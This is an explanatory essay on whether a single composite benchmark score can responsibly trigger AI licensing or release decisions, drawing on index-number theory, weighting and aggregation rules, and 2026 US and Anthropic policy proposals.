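# Can one composite capability score responsibly trigger AI licensing or deployment authority?

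## What would it mean for a capability score to trigger a licence?

A composite capability score is a single number calculated from an AI model's results on several tests. Research groups and companies publish these scores to rank models. Using a score to trigger a licence would go much further, because developers would need official permission to release or use any model that scored above a set line. The question became practical in the United States in 2026, when the federal government forced two advanced models off the public market and delayed the launch of a third.

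Combining several measurements into one score is what statisticians call an index number problem. A consumer price index turns thousands of prices into one figure, and somebody has to choose which prices to include, how much each one counts and how to combine them. A capability score involves the same choices, and a legal rule also needs a threshold. A hypothetical model scores 80 out of 100 for writing software, 60 for cyber attack and 40 for biology. Each result is an indicator, and each comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. The weights set how much each indicator counts. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 66. With equal weights, it is 60. The formula that combines the indicators is the aggregation rule. It need not be an average; a rule that takes the lowest result gives 40. If the law sets the threshold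 at 65, the developer needs a licence for this same model under the first formula but not under the other two.

### Three jobs for one number

A regulator could use a composite capability score in three ways, which public debate tends to conflate. The mildest is screening, where a high score only sends the model to specialists for closer examination. The second is a licensing trigger, where a score above a threshold obliges the developer to apply for approval, which officials grant or refuse on other evidence. The most ambitious is deployment authority, where the score alone determines whether the developer may release the model.

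These uses need scales that run in opposite directions. For screening and for a licensing trigger, a high score counts against the model because a more capable model could do more harm. For deployment authority, a high score has to mean that the model is fit for release. If both kinds of rule used the 66 from the example, the same score would make a licence compulsory and also award it, which is absurd.

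Granting permission to every model below the line is coherent, but it amounts to the same rule as requiring a licence above it. It clears the weak models, which few people were worried about, and leaves officials with no answer on the strong ones. For a strong model, the decision depends on facts that a capability test does not measure, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how hard it is to get round the refusals, and whether a thief could copy the whole system. Two developers might hold models that both score 66, one with good safeguards and one with none, and a sensible regulator would treat them differently. A score for release would therefore need other indicators, covering safeguards and security.

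### Misses and false alarms

Any threshold on a score produces two kinds of error: misses, when it fails to catch a dangerous model, and false alarms, when it catches a harmless one. In an invented example, developers finish 100 models in a year, and five of them are dangerous. A threshold of 65 catches four of the five, along with 15 harmless models. Lowering it to 55 catches all five, but also 40 harmless ones. As long as some harmless models outscore some dangerous ones, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and only a better test reduces both.

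The two errors harm different people. A miss mostly harms outsiders who had no say in the release, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers go down after an attack. A false alarm first harms the developer, who loses weeks of sales and perhaps a lead over competitors, and then customers who wanted the product. Some of those customers defend against attacks, so a false alarm can also reduce safety.

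How much each error matters depends on how the score is used. In screening, 15 false alarms mean 15 unnecessary rounds of testing, and even the line at 55 may be worthwhile. If the score alone decided release, those 15 products would be needlessly kept off the market, and the one missed product would be released with government approval. A line that is reasonable for screening can therefore be reckless as a rule for release, even if the tests stay the same.

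### How the United States controls release now

The nearest thing to a score-based trigger in American policy is *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It followed an April announcement by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlighted this choice because the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

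Designation has modest formal consequences. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release typically comes after that partner phase, so the wait can run longer than 30 days. An earlier proposal had set the review at 90 days. Section 3(c) disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

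In form, this is screening in a single domain, but commentators disagree about what it might grow into. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the benchmark as groundwork for a mandatory regime, because it would give the government its own way to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous line. A more sceptical article in the legal forum Just Security argues that a compulsory permit would need statutory authority that Trump did not invoke, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run one without it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warns that dangerous models could be missed if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

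Officials finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the threshold is classified too, and developers learn it only "as appropriate". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* calls this a classified yardstick. A company planning its next model may therefore have to guess the threshold.

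Some of the content came out anyway. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people who knew about a White House briefing on 4 August, reported that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. The last two criteria have no clear definition. The criteria are also odd substitutes for a threshold, because "state-of-the-art" is a rank, which a model can lose without changing if a competitor releases something better, and "closed-source" describes how a company distributes a model, not what the model can do. If two models had identical cyber results and anyone could download one of them, only the other could be covered, even though the downloadable model can't be recalled. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pointed out that the exclusion seems to apply to the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek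 and Moonshot AI, the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The definition would then leave out any of those models that turned out to be dangerous.

During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have only limited use of it. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source labs have a different complaint, that customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to handle oversight, where people can see and question it.

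### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. He relies more on what happened over the summer than on the text of the order. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for this. On 8 July, it was reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but he argues that together they do, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have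 it, and because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product will treat a government request as a command.

He thinks secrecy makes this worse, because a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through without anyone seeing the favouritism. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October, still listed as unsettled which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it precludes sharing models with foreign governments.

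The charge has also come from outside Trump's opponents on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made it on 26 June, citing the same two episodes, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute spoke of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Two episodes in one summer are limited evidence of a system, and Conner himself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, OpenAI's account of its launch is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary scheme. The Commerce Department acted against Fable and Mythos seven weeks before the benchmark was due, so its decision can hardly have been based on a threshold that the agencies had until August to set.

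Outsiders therefore cannot count the errors. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that developers now know the government can suspend a flagship product with little warning and under criteria the public has never seen. Without those criteria and the test results, no outsider can check whether Fable was a dangerous model that officials rightly caught or a false alarm. This matters beyond Anthropic because, in the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. When the government holds back a harmless model, those institutions cannot use it to defend themselves.

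### What Anthropic and its chief executive propose

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to stop a release, but through a public procedure. Its legislative proposal, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in training) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and the developer's risk assessment.

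On the power to block, Anthropic offers a menu. In one version an agency could act only on a short list of violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards counted.

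The remedies range from fines, to a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the fault, to limits on models already in use. Optional safeguards would require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk.

Here, training compute and money determine which models are covered, while the substantive ground for blocking a release is the danger that remains in a named area after safeguards. The two decisions rest on different evidence, and using a single score for both would remove that separation. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense. One of its safeguards, against favouritism, would also hold all covered models "of equivalent capabilities" to the same standards, and to apply it an agency would need some way to tell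 when two models are equivalent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the political case the same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared AI models to aircraft and proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party above a compute threshold and government power to block a release only because of the four risks. Politico obtained a later draft in October. Under that draft, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No benchmark reports its results in dollars or casualties, so somebody would have to translate test scores into expected harm, and much of the decision would depend on that estimate.

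By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was calling for broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Testing would again be done by domain, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the list as biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". The power to block would now cover training runs and a company's internal use of a model as well as commercial release, subject to a well-defined administrative process.

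The pacing principle comes closest to a general score. Amodei had earlier floated a limit on the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. *AI*, a newsletter commentary by Parekh (2026), reports that he now prefers to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security, and describes the combined result as close to a "license to train". There could be one general threshold or a set of domain thresholds, and the choice would change which models are covered. Either way, a developer with strong enough safeguards could go ahead, so the capability result alone would not determine whether a model is blocked.

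Apart from that principle, the triggers in these plans are domain tests or training compute, which state laws and the European Union's AI Act already use. Pacing also has advocates outside the companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the research group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Any such rule needs a way to measure that level, and a composite score is one candidate.

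## How are the weights in a composite score chosen?

Economists have argued over weights since the nineteenth century, mostly because they wanted to measure inflation. The obvious weights for a price index are the quantities people buy. But people buy less of whatever has become expensive, so the old and new quantities produce different inflation rates.

Étienne Laspeyres used the old quantities in 1871, and Hermann Paasche used the new ones in 1874. With p for a price, q for a quantity, 0 for the old year, 1 for the new year and Σ for a sum over all goods, their formulas are:

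Laspeyres index = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche index = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁

Suppose a household buys only rice and pasta. Last year both cost £1 a bag, and the household bought 60 bags of rice and 40 of pasta. This year rice costs £2, pasta still costs £1, and the household buys 20 bags of rice and 80 of pasta. The Laspeyres index uses last year's basket, which has gone up from £100 to £160, so it gives inflation of 60%. The Paasche index uses this year's basket, which would have cost £100 last year and costs £120 now, so it gives 20%. Both figures are correct, and each uses a basket the household really bought.

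*The making of index numbers in the early 1920s* (Cruz e Silva and Almeida, 2020) describes how the American economist Irving Fisher, in opposition to Francis Edgeworth, looked for one formula that would suit every purpose. Fisher put the candidates through tests. The time reversal test, for example, requires that an index return to 1 if prices rise and then fall all the way back. The Laspeyres index fails this test. In the rice example, it is multiplied by 1.60 when prices rise, but only by 100/120, or 0.83, when they fall back and the baskets are swapped, so it ends a third higher than it started. According to *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021), such failures upset the Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson so much that he proposed giving up index numbers altogether.

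Fisher's preferred formula takes the square root of the product of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, which gives inflation of 39% for the household. Diewert lists 20 tests and shows that only this formula passes all of them, but other lists favour other formulas. One such list combines six basic tests with circularity, which requires that the change from year 0 to year 1, times the change from year 1 to year 2, equal the direct change from year 0 to year 2. Only a geometric average with fixed weights passes these tests, and its weights become outdated when spending shifts. Another list favours the Törnqvist index, which fails nine of Diewert's 20 tests. *An impossibility result*, a short online guide, reports a theorem by Bert Balk that no formula can meet three demands at once: circularity, an index of 1 when prices stay the same, and a fit with the national accounts.

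The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch concluded in *The Problem of Index Numbers* that arguments about the "most correct" weights stay vague until somebody defines exactly what the index means. Price statisticians can start from how households divide their spending, but capability scores have no equivalent basis for giving, say, cyber attack a weight of 30% and biology 20%.

### From test results to one number

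Builders of other composite scores often use the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It deals with scores for countries, but the arithmetic is the same for AI models. Weighting is the sixth of the handbook's ten steps for building a score.

The builder starts by defining what the score should measure, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Even this first step is contentious for a licensing score. Office work belongs in the score if the aim is to measure general ability, but mostly doesn't if the aim is to measure the capacity for mass harm.

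Next the builder selects indicators, ideally for their relevance and not just because the data exist, and fills in missing results. If AI developers choose which results to publish, a missing result is hard to interpret. It may mean that the model did badly or, under a licensing rule, that it did too well. According to the handbook, no statistical test can detect whether results are missing because of what their values would have been. The builder then studies how the indicators are correlated.

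Normalisation then puts the indicators on a common scale, because averaging a pass rate with a number of hours makes no sense. The min-max method gives the weakest model 0, the strongest 100, and the others scores in between. Suppose results on a cyber benchmark run from 20 to 60. A model with a result of 50 gets (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 75 points out of 100. If a competitor then releases a model with a result of 100, the first model gets (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 37.5 points, and might drop below a legal threshold even though it hasn't changed. Officials could freeze the range in a base year, but later models may then score far above 100. Standardisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of spread), so new releases also change existing models' scores unless officials freeze those two figures.

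The next step is to choose the weights and the aggregation rule. In a weighted average, the weights determine how many points in one area offset a point lost in another. If cyber has a weight of 0.4 and biology 0.2, one point of cyber counts as much as two points of biology.

The seventh step is to vary the choices and see how the results change. The OECD handbook does this with the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations score, ranking 23 countries on eight indicators with five weighting methods. Finland comes first every time. South Korea comes fifth with equal weights and second with one type of expert weights, which put 25% on university enrolment in science and 21% on technology exports. Norway ranks between fifth and sixteenth, depending on the method. The choice of method therefore doesn't affect which country leads, but it does affect whether Norway makes a cutoff at tenth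 place.

The handbook recommends composite scores for starting discussions and attracting public interest, which are much more modest uses than deciding who needs a licence.

### Who or what sets the weights

Equal weights are the most common choice, but they still reflect a judgement that a point on one test matters exactly as much as a point on any other. They also make each area's total weight depend on how many tests it has. If a score includes three cyber benchmarks and one for biology, each at 25%, cyber gets three quarters of the total weight even though nobody decided that it should. Averaging within each area first would prevent this, but somebody would then have to define the areas.

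Using expert weights makes the judgement explicit. In the simplest method, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the average division becomes the weights. In the analytic hierarchy process, the method that moved South Korea up to second place, experts compare the indicators two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. This also exposes contradictions, as when someone puts A over B, B over C and C over A. Both methods assume that the right experts were chosen and that they are all answering the same question. The OECD handbook reports that experts struggle with more than about ten indicators, and that they may give points to whatever they think governments have neglected.

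Who should choose the weights depends on the subject. For a biodiversity index, the handbook recommends biodiversity experts over ornithologists, who know only one part of the subject. For weighting the economy against the environment, it treats ordinary voters as the experts because the question is political. Weighting cyber attacks against biological weapons looks like the same type of question. Specialists can estimate how likely each harm is, but they have no special authority on which harms a society should most want to avoid. When the weights or the threshold are classified, voters have no say in them.

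Principal components analysis sets weights without experts. It finds the combination of indicators that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models, and gives high weights to indicators that rise and fall together. This makes sense if the score should measure what the indicators have in common, but that may be the wrong assumption for licensing. If most benchmark scores rise together but scores on a biology benchmark vary independently, a composite that keeps only the main component will give biology little weight. Exceptional skill at designing pathogens will then barely raise a model's score.

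Builders can keep more components, but technical settings then affect the weights. In the handbook's technology example, university enrolment got a weight of 16% with one standard method of extracting the components and 2% with another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to estimate a single general score for each model, also gets its implied weights from data.

The remaining option is to fit the weights to an outcome. If regulators knew which past models had caused serious harm, they could pick the weights that best separated those models from the harmless ones, without having to argue over how much cyber capability should count relative to biology. This works if the outcome has occurred often enough to estimate the weights, and if the relationship between the capabilities and the outcome holds for the next generation of models. The OECD handbook briefly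 notes that a builder can choose weights to maximise the correlation with some measurable outcome, and warns against reading correlation as cause.

There is almost no data on catastrophic harm from AI. Even in the invented example, where five of the 100 models were dangerous, many different sets of weights would fit the record about equally well. Regulators could use a substitute outcome, such as how much a model helps novices in a supervised biology trial. But if they had that result for every model, they could act on it directly and would have less need for the composite.

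### Three models and one line

Suppose a law requires a licence for any model with a composite score of 60 or more, where the score is a weighted average of four benchmarks. Developers apply for licences for three hypothetical models.

| Model | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Office work | Composite, equal weights | Composite, 0.4 on cyber and 0.2 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 92 | 30 | 40 | 58 | 55 | 62.4 |
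| Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Z | 45 | 50 | 62 | 91 | 62 | 58.6 |

With equal weights, X does not need a licence, although it has by far the best cyber results, and Z does, mostly because it scores well on office work. The composite ranks the three models in the reverse order of their cyber results. If lawmakers then give the cyber test twice the weight of every other test, X needs a licence and Z does not, even though neither model has been retrained or retested.

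With an intermediate weight of 0.345 on cyber and the rest split equally, X scores 59.7 and Z scores 59.8, so only Y has to apply, even though it isn't outstanding at anything. As long as the other three benchmarks count equally, no weight on cyber requires both X and Z to apply. Other weights do, such as 0.4 on cyber and 0.6 on office work, but then biology and AI research count for nothing.

The choice of test can also change the outcome. Suppose the agency adopts a harder cyber benchmark and X scores 85 on it instead of 92. Under the cyber-heavy weights, its composite drops from 62.4 to 59.6, which is again below the trigger. A law that fixed the weights but let officials replace the benchmarks would still leave them much of the decision.

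A defender of the composite could propose lowering the threshold to 55. That would catch all three models under both sets of weights in the table, but it would also produce more false alarms among models not in the table. Other kinds of averages would sort X, Y and Z differently again. The right threshold, like the right weights, depends on whether the law is meant to catch X or Z, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

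### Stated weight and real influence

Even if lawmakers agreed on the weights, the numbers in the statute might be a poor guide to how much each test affects the results. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain why with the example of a university dean who grades professors on publications, teaching and administration, weighted at one third each. Suppose publication scores have a variance of 7 across professors, the other two have a variance of 1 each, and the three are uncorrelated. Publications then account for seven ninths of the variation in the grades, and teaching and administration for one ninth each (the paper prints 1/63, an arithmetic slip).

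The dean can fix this by standardising the three indicators. But suppose scores for teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Although each indicator still has a weight of one third, teaching and administration now each have nearly three times the influence of publications, because a professor who is strong in one is usually strong in the other.

To measure real influence, Paruolo and colleagues use the correlation ratio, which goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson. For an indicator x and a composite y it is:

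S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

E(y | x) is the average composite score among all cases with the same value of x, and V is the variance. If those averages vary a lot with x, the indicator has a strong influence. An S of 0.8 means that holding the indicator fixed would, on average, remove 80% of the variance in the composite. When the relationship is a straight line, S is the squared correlation between the indicator and the composite.

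They applied this to six well-known indices. In the 2008 Times Higher Education Supplement ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only a 9% share of the total influence, while a survey of employers had a stated weight of 10% and a share of about 24%. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, the stated weights ran from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income, yet S was 0.81 for enrolment and 0.84 for income. The indicators were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". The worst mismatch was in the Sustainable Society Index, where two components had the same stated weight, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variation and fixing the other less than a tenth.

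Paruolo and colleagues tried to adjust the weights in five of the indices so that each indicator had the influence the builders had promised. For four of the five, no set of positive weights achieved this.

The stated weights still accurately describe how each test affects a single model's score. Ten more points on a test with a weight of 0.2 add two points to the composite. The correlation ratio shows which tests separate the models from one another. If cyber results run from 20 to 90 while every model gets between 40 and 45 in biology, biology will rarely determine which models cross the threshold, even with a weight of 25%. A legislator who had insisted on that 25% as a safeguard against biological weapons would get much less protection than the weight suggests. Each test's influence also changes whenever new models arrive, so officials would have to keep measuring it.

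### What happens to real AI rankings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examines suites of AI benchmarks for similar problems. It treats a suite as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some suites average each model's scores across tasks. Others use only the order of the models on each task, and rank models by how often they beat one another.

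Suites that combine rankings fall under a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- No single task dictates the result.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also finishes ahead overall.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.

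AI suites break the last condition. In an example with nine tasks, models 1 and 2 each win ten pairwise comparisons and tie for first place, while model 3 wins seven. When a fourth model is added, model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16 (the paper has 17, which doesn't affect the outcome). Yet the first three models are in the same order as before on every task. If American officials used win rates to decide which models have "state-of-the-art capabilities", one of the reported criteria for coverage, a developer's status could change when a new model is added to the comparison.

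Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to suites that average scores, as the composite for X, Y and Z does. For such suites, Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if some of the answers in a task's answer key were replaced with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but preserves their order, so they call it an irrelevant change. In an average, it affects the ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight. Their experiment therefore amounts to a search for the weights that change the ranking most.

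The search covered seven suites. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks and 100 models, it reversed the order of 54% of model pairs and moved one model 86% of the way along the table. On SuperGLUE, whose eight language tasks are similar, it reversed 12% of pairs and moved one model 33% of the way. Across the suites, the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the less stable the overall ranking was. The correlation between these differences and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96.

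These are worst cases, and the search could turn about 99% of a task's answers into noise, which is hard to call trivial. But the results were still troubling when every task had to keep at least half of its answers, so that no weight could fall below half of the largest. Under that limit, the search reversed 13% of pairs on OpenLLM and moved one model by about 45 places. The change from equal weights to 0.4 and 0.2 in the example of X, Y and Z is within the same limit.

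For eleven suites that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added the weaker models that would most change the order of that top group. In more than half of the suites, at least one top model moved by half the length of the group's ranking or more. That can be a small shift, because some of these rankings are very short. In the suites with 26 models, the top fifth is five models, so half the length is two places.

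The suites date from 2018 to 2023 and the models in them are obsolete, but averages and win rates still work the same way. A suite's builder can get a stable ranking by choosing tasks that agree, but then a single task would produce nearly the same ranking as the whole suite. A licensing score that covers both hacking and biology can't rely on the two sets of results agreeing. The choice of weights will matter little if the two abilities rise together in real models, but otherwise it may decide which developers need a licence.

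## Can strength in one area offset weakness in another?

An aggregation rule is compensatory if a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. With equal weights, model X's composite was 55, below the licence trigger of 60, because its scores of 30 in biology and 40 in AI research offset its 92 in cyber attack. Compensation is reasonable in a school report, where good marks in history may fairly make up for poor ones in chemistry. In a score meant to detect danger, it lets weakness in biology offset strength in cyber attack, even though that weakness does not make an attack less harmful to its victims.

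### The exchange rate in a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another at a fixed rate, set by the ratio of their weights, regardless of the starting scores. With equal weights, a model that gains ten points in cyber attack and loses ten in office work keeps the same composite, whether its cyber score rose from 10 to 20 or from 85 to 95. Yet the rise from 10 to 20 might make no practical difference, while the rise from 85 to 95 might let an amateur break into a hospital network.

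The OECD handbook points out that weights in a sum act as trade-offs between areas, not as measures of importance. People who give biology a high weight usually do so because they think biology is important, but the high weight also means that a poor biology result cancels out more of a strong cyber result.

The handbook illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different. As a compromise, the handbook offers the geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root. The uneven country then scores 2.14, and the even one still scores 6.

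### From minimum to maximum in one formula

The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family called power means. For results x₁ to xₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the formula is:

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much the high results count relative to the low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the lowest result as p falls towards minus infinity, and the highest result as p rises towards infinity.

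Model X's results are 92, 30, 40 and 58. With an exponent of 4, the cyber result of 92 becomes about 71.6 million, which is 83% of the sum, because the fourth powers of the other three results add up to only 14.7 million. The average of all four is 21.6 million, and its fourth root is 68.2.

The table shows the outcome for models X and Z when all four tests are weighted equally. Z was the best model at office work (91) and scored 45, 50 and 62 on the other three tests.

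| Rule | X, all four tests | Z, all four tests | X without office work | Z without office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Geometric mean | 50.3 | 59.7 | 48.0 | 51.9 |
| Arithmetic mean | 55 | 62 | 54 | 52.3 |
| Power mean, exponent 4 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 53.8 |
| Maximum | 92 | 91 | 92 | 62 |

Model Y, with 60 on every test, scores 60 under every rule.

The exponent also changes the exchange rate between two indicators to (w₁/w₂) × (x₁/x₂)^(p−1), so the rate depends on the results. Under the arithmetic mean, a small gain for X in cyber raises the composite as much as an equal gain in biology. Under the geometric mean, it raises the composite as much as a biology gain a third as large, and with an exponent of 4, as much as one 29 times as large.

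### All-round competence and single dangers

A low exponent makes sense if the score should measure all-round competence. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with a severe gap in memory or reasoning isn't generally intelligent, however high its average. Fourati recalculated the composite from GPT-5's published scores on ten human-like abilities. The arithmetic mean was 58%, but the geometric mean was only 16%, mainly because GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories.

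A single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with one millionth of the full score. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 40%. The choice of floor, a technical detail few legislators would notice, can therefore more than double the result.

Fourati's preferred measure averages the power mean over exponents from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. Because the range stops at the arithmetic mean, exceptional strength in one area can never raise the score above a simple average. That suits a definition of general intelligence but would be a serious fault in a licensing trigger. A model that was excellent at hacking but had a very poor memory would look safer than a mediocre all-rounder. In the table, the geometric mean puts X almost ten points below Z, even though X's cyber score is twice Z's.

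A hazard trigger needs a rule close to the maximum, but the choice of tests matters just as much. When all four tests count, Z exceeds the trigger of 60 under the maximum because of its office work, and it scores higher than X with an exponent of 4. Without the office-work test, X is well above the trigger under both rules. Z exceeds it only under the maximum, by two points, because of its AI research.

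Even a high exponent cannot fully replace the maximum, because adding tests can dilute a high score in the composite without lowering the maximum. Suppose officials extend the score to ten hazards, and a model gets 92 on one and 30 on the other nine. With an exponent of 4, its composite is 53, so it needs no licence even though its maximum is still 92.

For a release score based on safeguards and security, the opposite rule makes more sense, with the overall score set by the lowest component score. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, so excellent protection against biological misuse should not make up for poor protection against theft. American health officials have adopted a milder version of this rule, capping a hospital's overall rating when its safety results are poor.

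### How air quality officials handle peaks

Environmental agencies have faced the same choice for decades. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes Pindex, an early pollution index that officials in the San Francisco Bay Area introduced in the 1960s. It divided the amount of each pollutant by a level known to be harmful and added up the results. One pollutant at 100% of its harmful level therefore counted the same as five pollutants at 20% of theirs, although the second mixture might hurt nobody.

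The US Air Quality Index, which dates from 1976, is the highest of five pollutant scores for the day. The Environmental Protection Agency calculates each score by converting the pollutant's concentration to a scale that runs up to 500. This conversion matters as much as taking the maximum, because it ties each pollutant's scale to its effects on health. Ozone at 0.070 parts per million and carbon monoxide at 9.4 parts per million both score 100, the top of the "moderate" band. If the index used the highest raw concentration instead, it would nearly always have reported carbon monoxide.

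Using the maximum also has a flaw, because it ignores all the lower scores. Roberts and colleagues show this with two imaginary days. On the first, one pollutant is at 301 and the other four are at 25, so the air is officially "hazardous". On the second, all five are at 300, so the air is only "very unhealthy". Most people would rather breathe the first day's air, and the one-point difference between the maximums could be a measurement error.

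Errors also cause more trouble under a maximum than under an average, because one freak result can set off the trigger instead of being partly evened out by the others. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless model over the line, and the errors are independent, the model has about a 40% chance of a false alarm. For screening, officials could repeat the test that set off the trigger. Using a maximum to decide release without such a check would be much harder to defend.

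### Which averages suit which scales

Using the maximum also requires that a score of 92 in cyber mean the same degree of danger as a 92 in biology. Averages need comparable scales too, and *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) works out how comparable they must be. It calls an index meaningful if its ranking of two situations stays the same after any permissible change of scale, such as from kilograms to pounds.

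Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example with Dutch pollution figures. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. Their average fell from 258 to 255, which suggests the environment improved. But scientists can also express the phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as much. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, which suggests the environment got worse. The geometric mean falls in both cases, because multiplying one indicator by ten multiplies both years' scores by the same factor.

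The general result depends on which features of each indicator people may freely change. It assumes that the index varies smoothly with its indicators and improves whenever one of them improves.

| Scales of the indicators | Example | What gives a meaningful index |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed zeros, separate units | Weights of different pollutants | Weighted geometric mean, for positive values |
| Separate zeros, one common unit | Temperatures in Celsius above different baselines | Weighted arithmetic mean |
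| Separate zeros and separate units | Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit | No combination |
| Fixed zeros, one common unit | Sums of money in one currency | Several rules, including all power means |

In the third case, even weaker assumptions allow only a "dictatorial" index, which depends on one indicator alone.

Benchmark percentages all run from 0 to 100, and their arithmetic mean is a good measure of the share of tasks a model solved, on average across the tests. For that purpose, they belong in the last row. But a licensing authority wants to know about dangerous ability, and as measures of ability the percentages have neither a common unit nor a natural zero. Ten points on an easy test may represent less progress than two on a hard one, and a model that scores 0% on a very hard biology test may still know a lot of biology. As measures of ability, then, the percentages are close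 to the third row, where no combination works.

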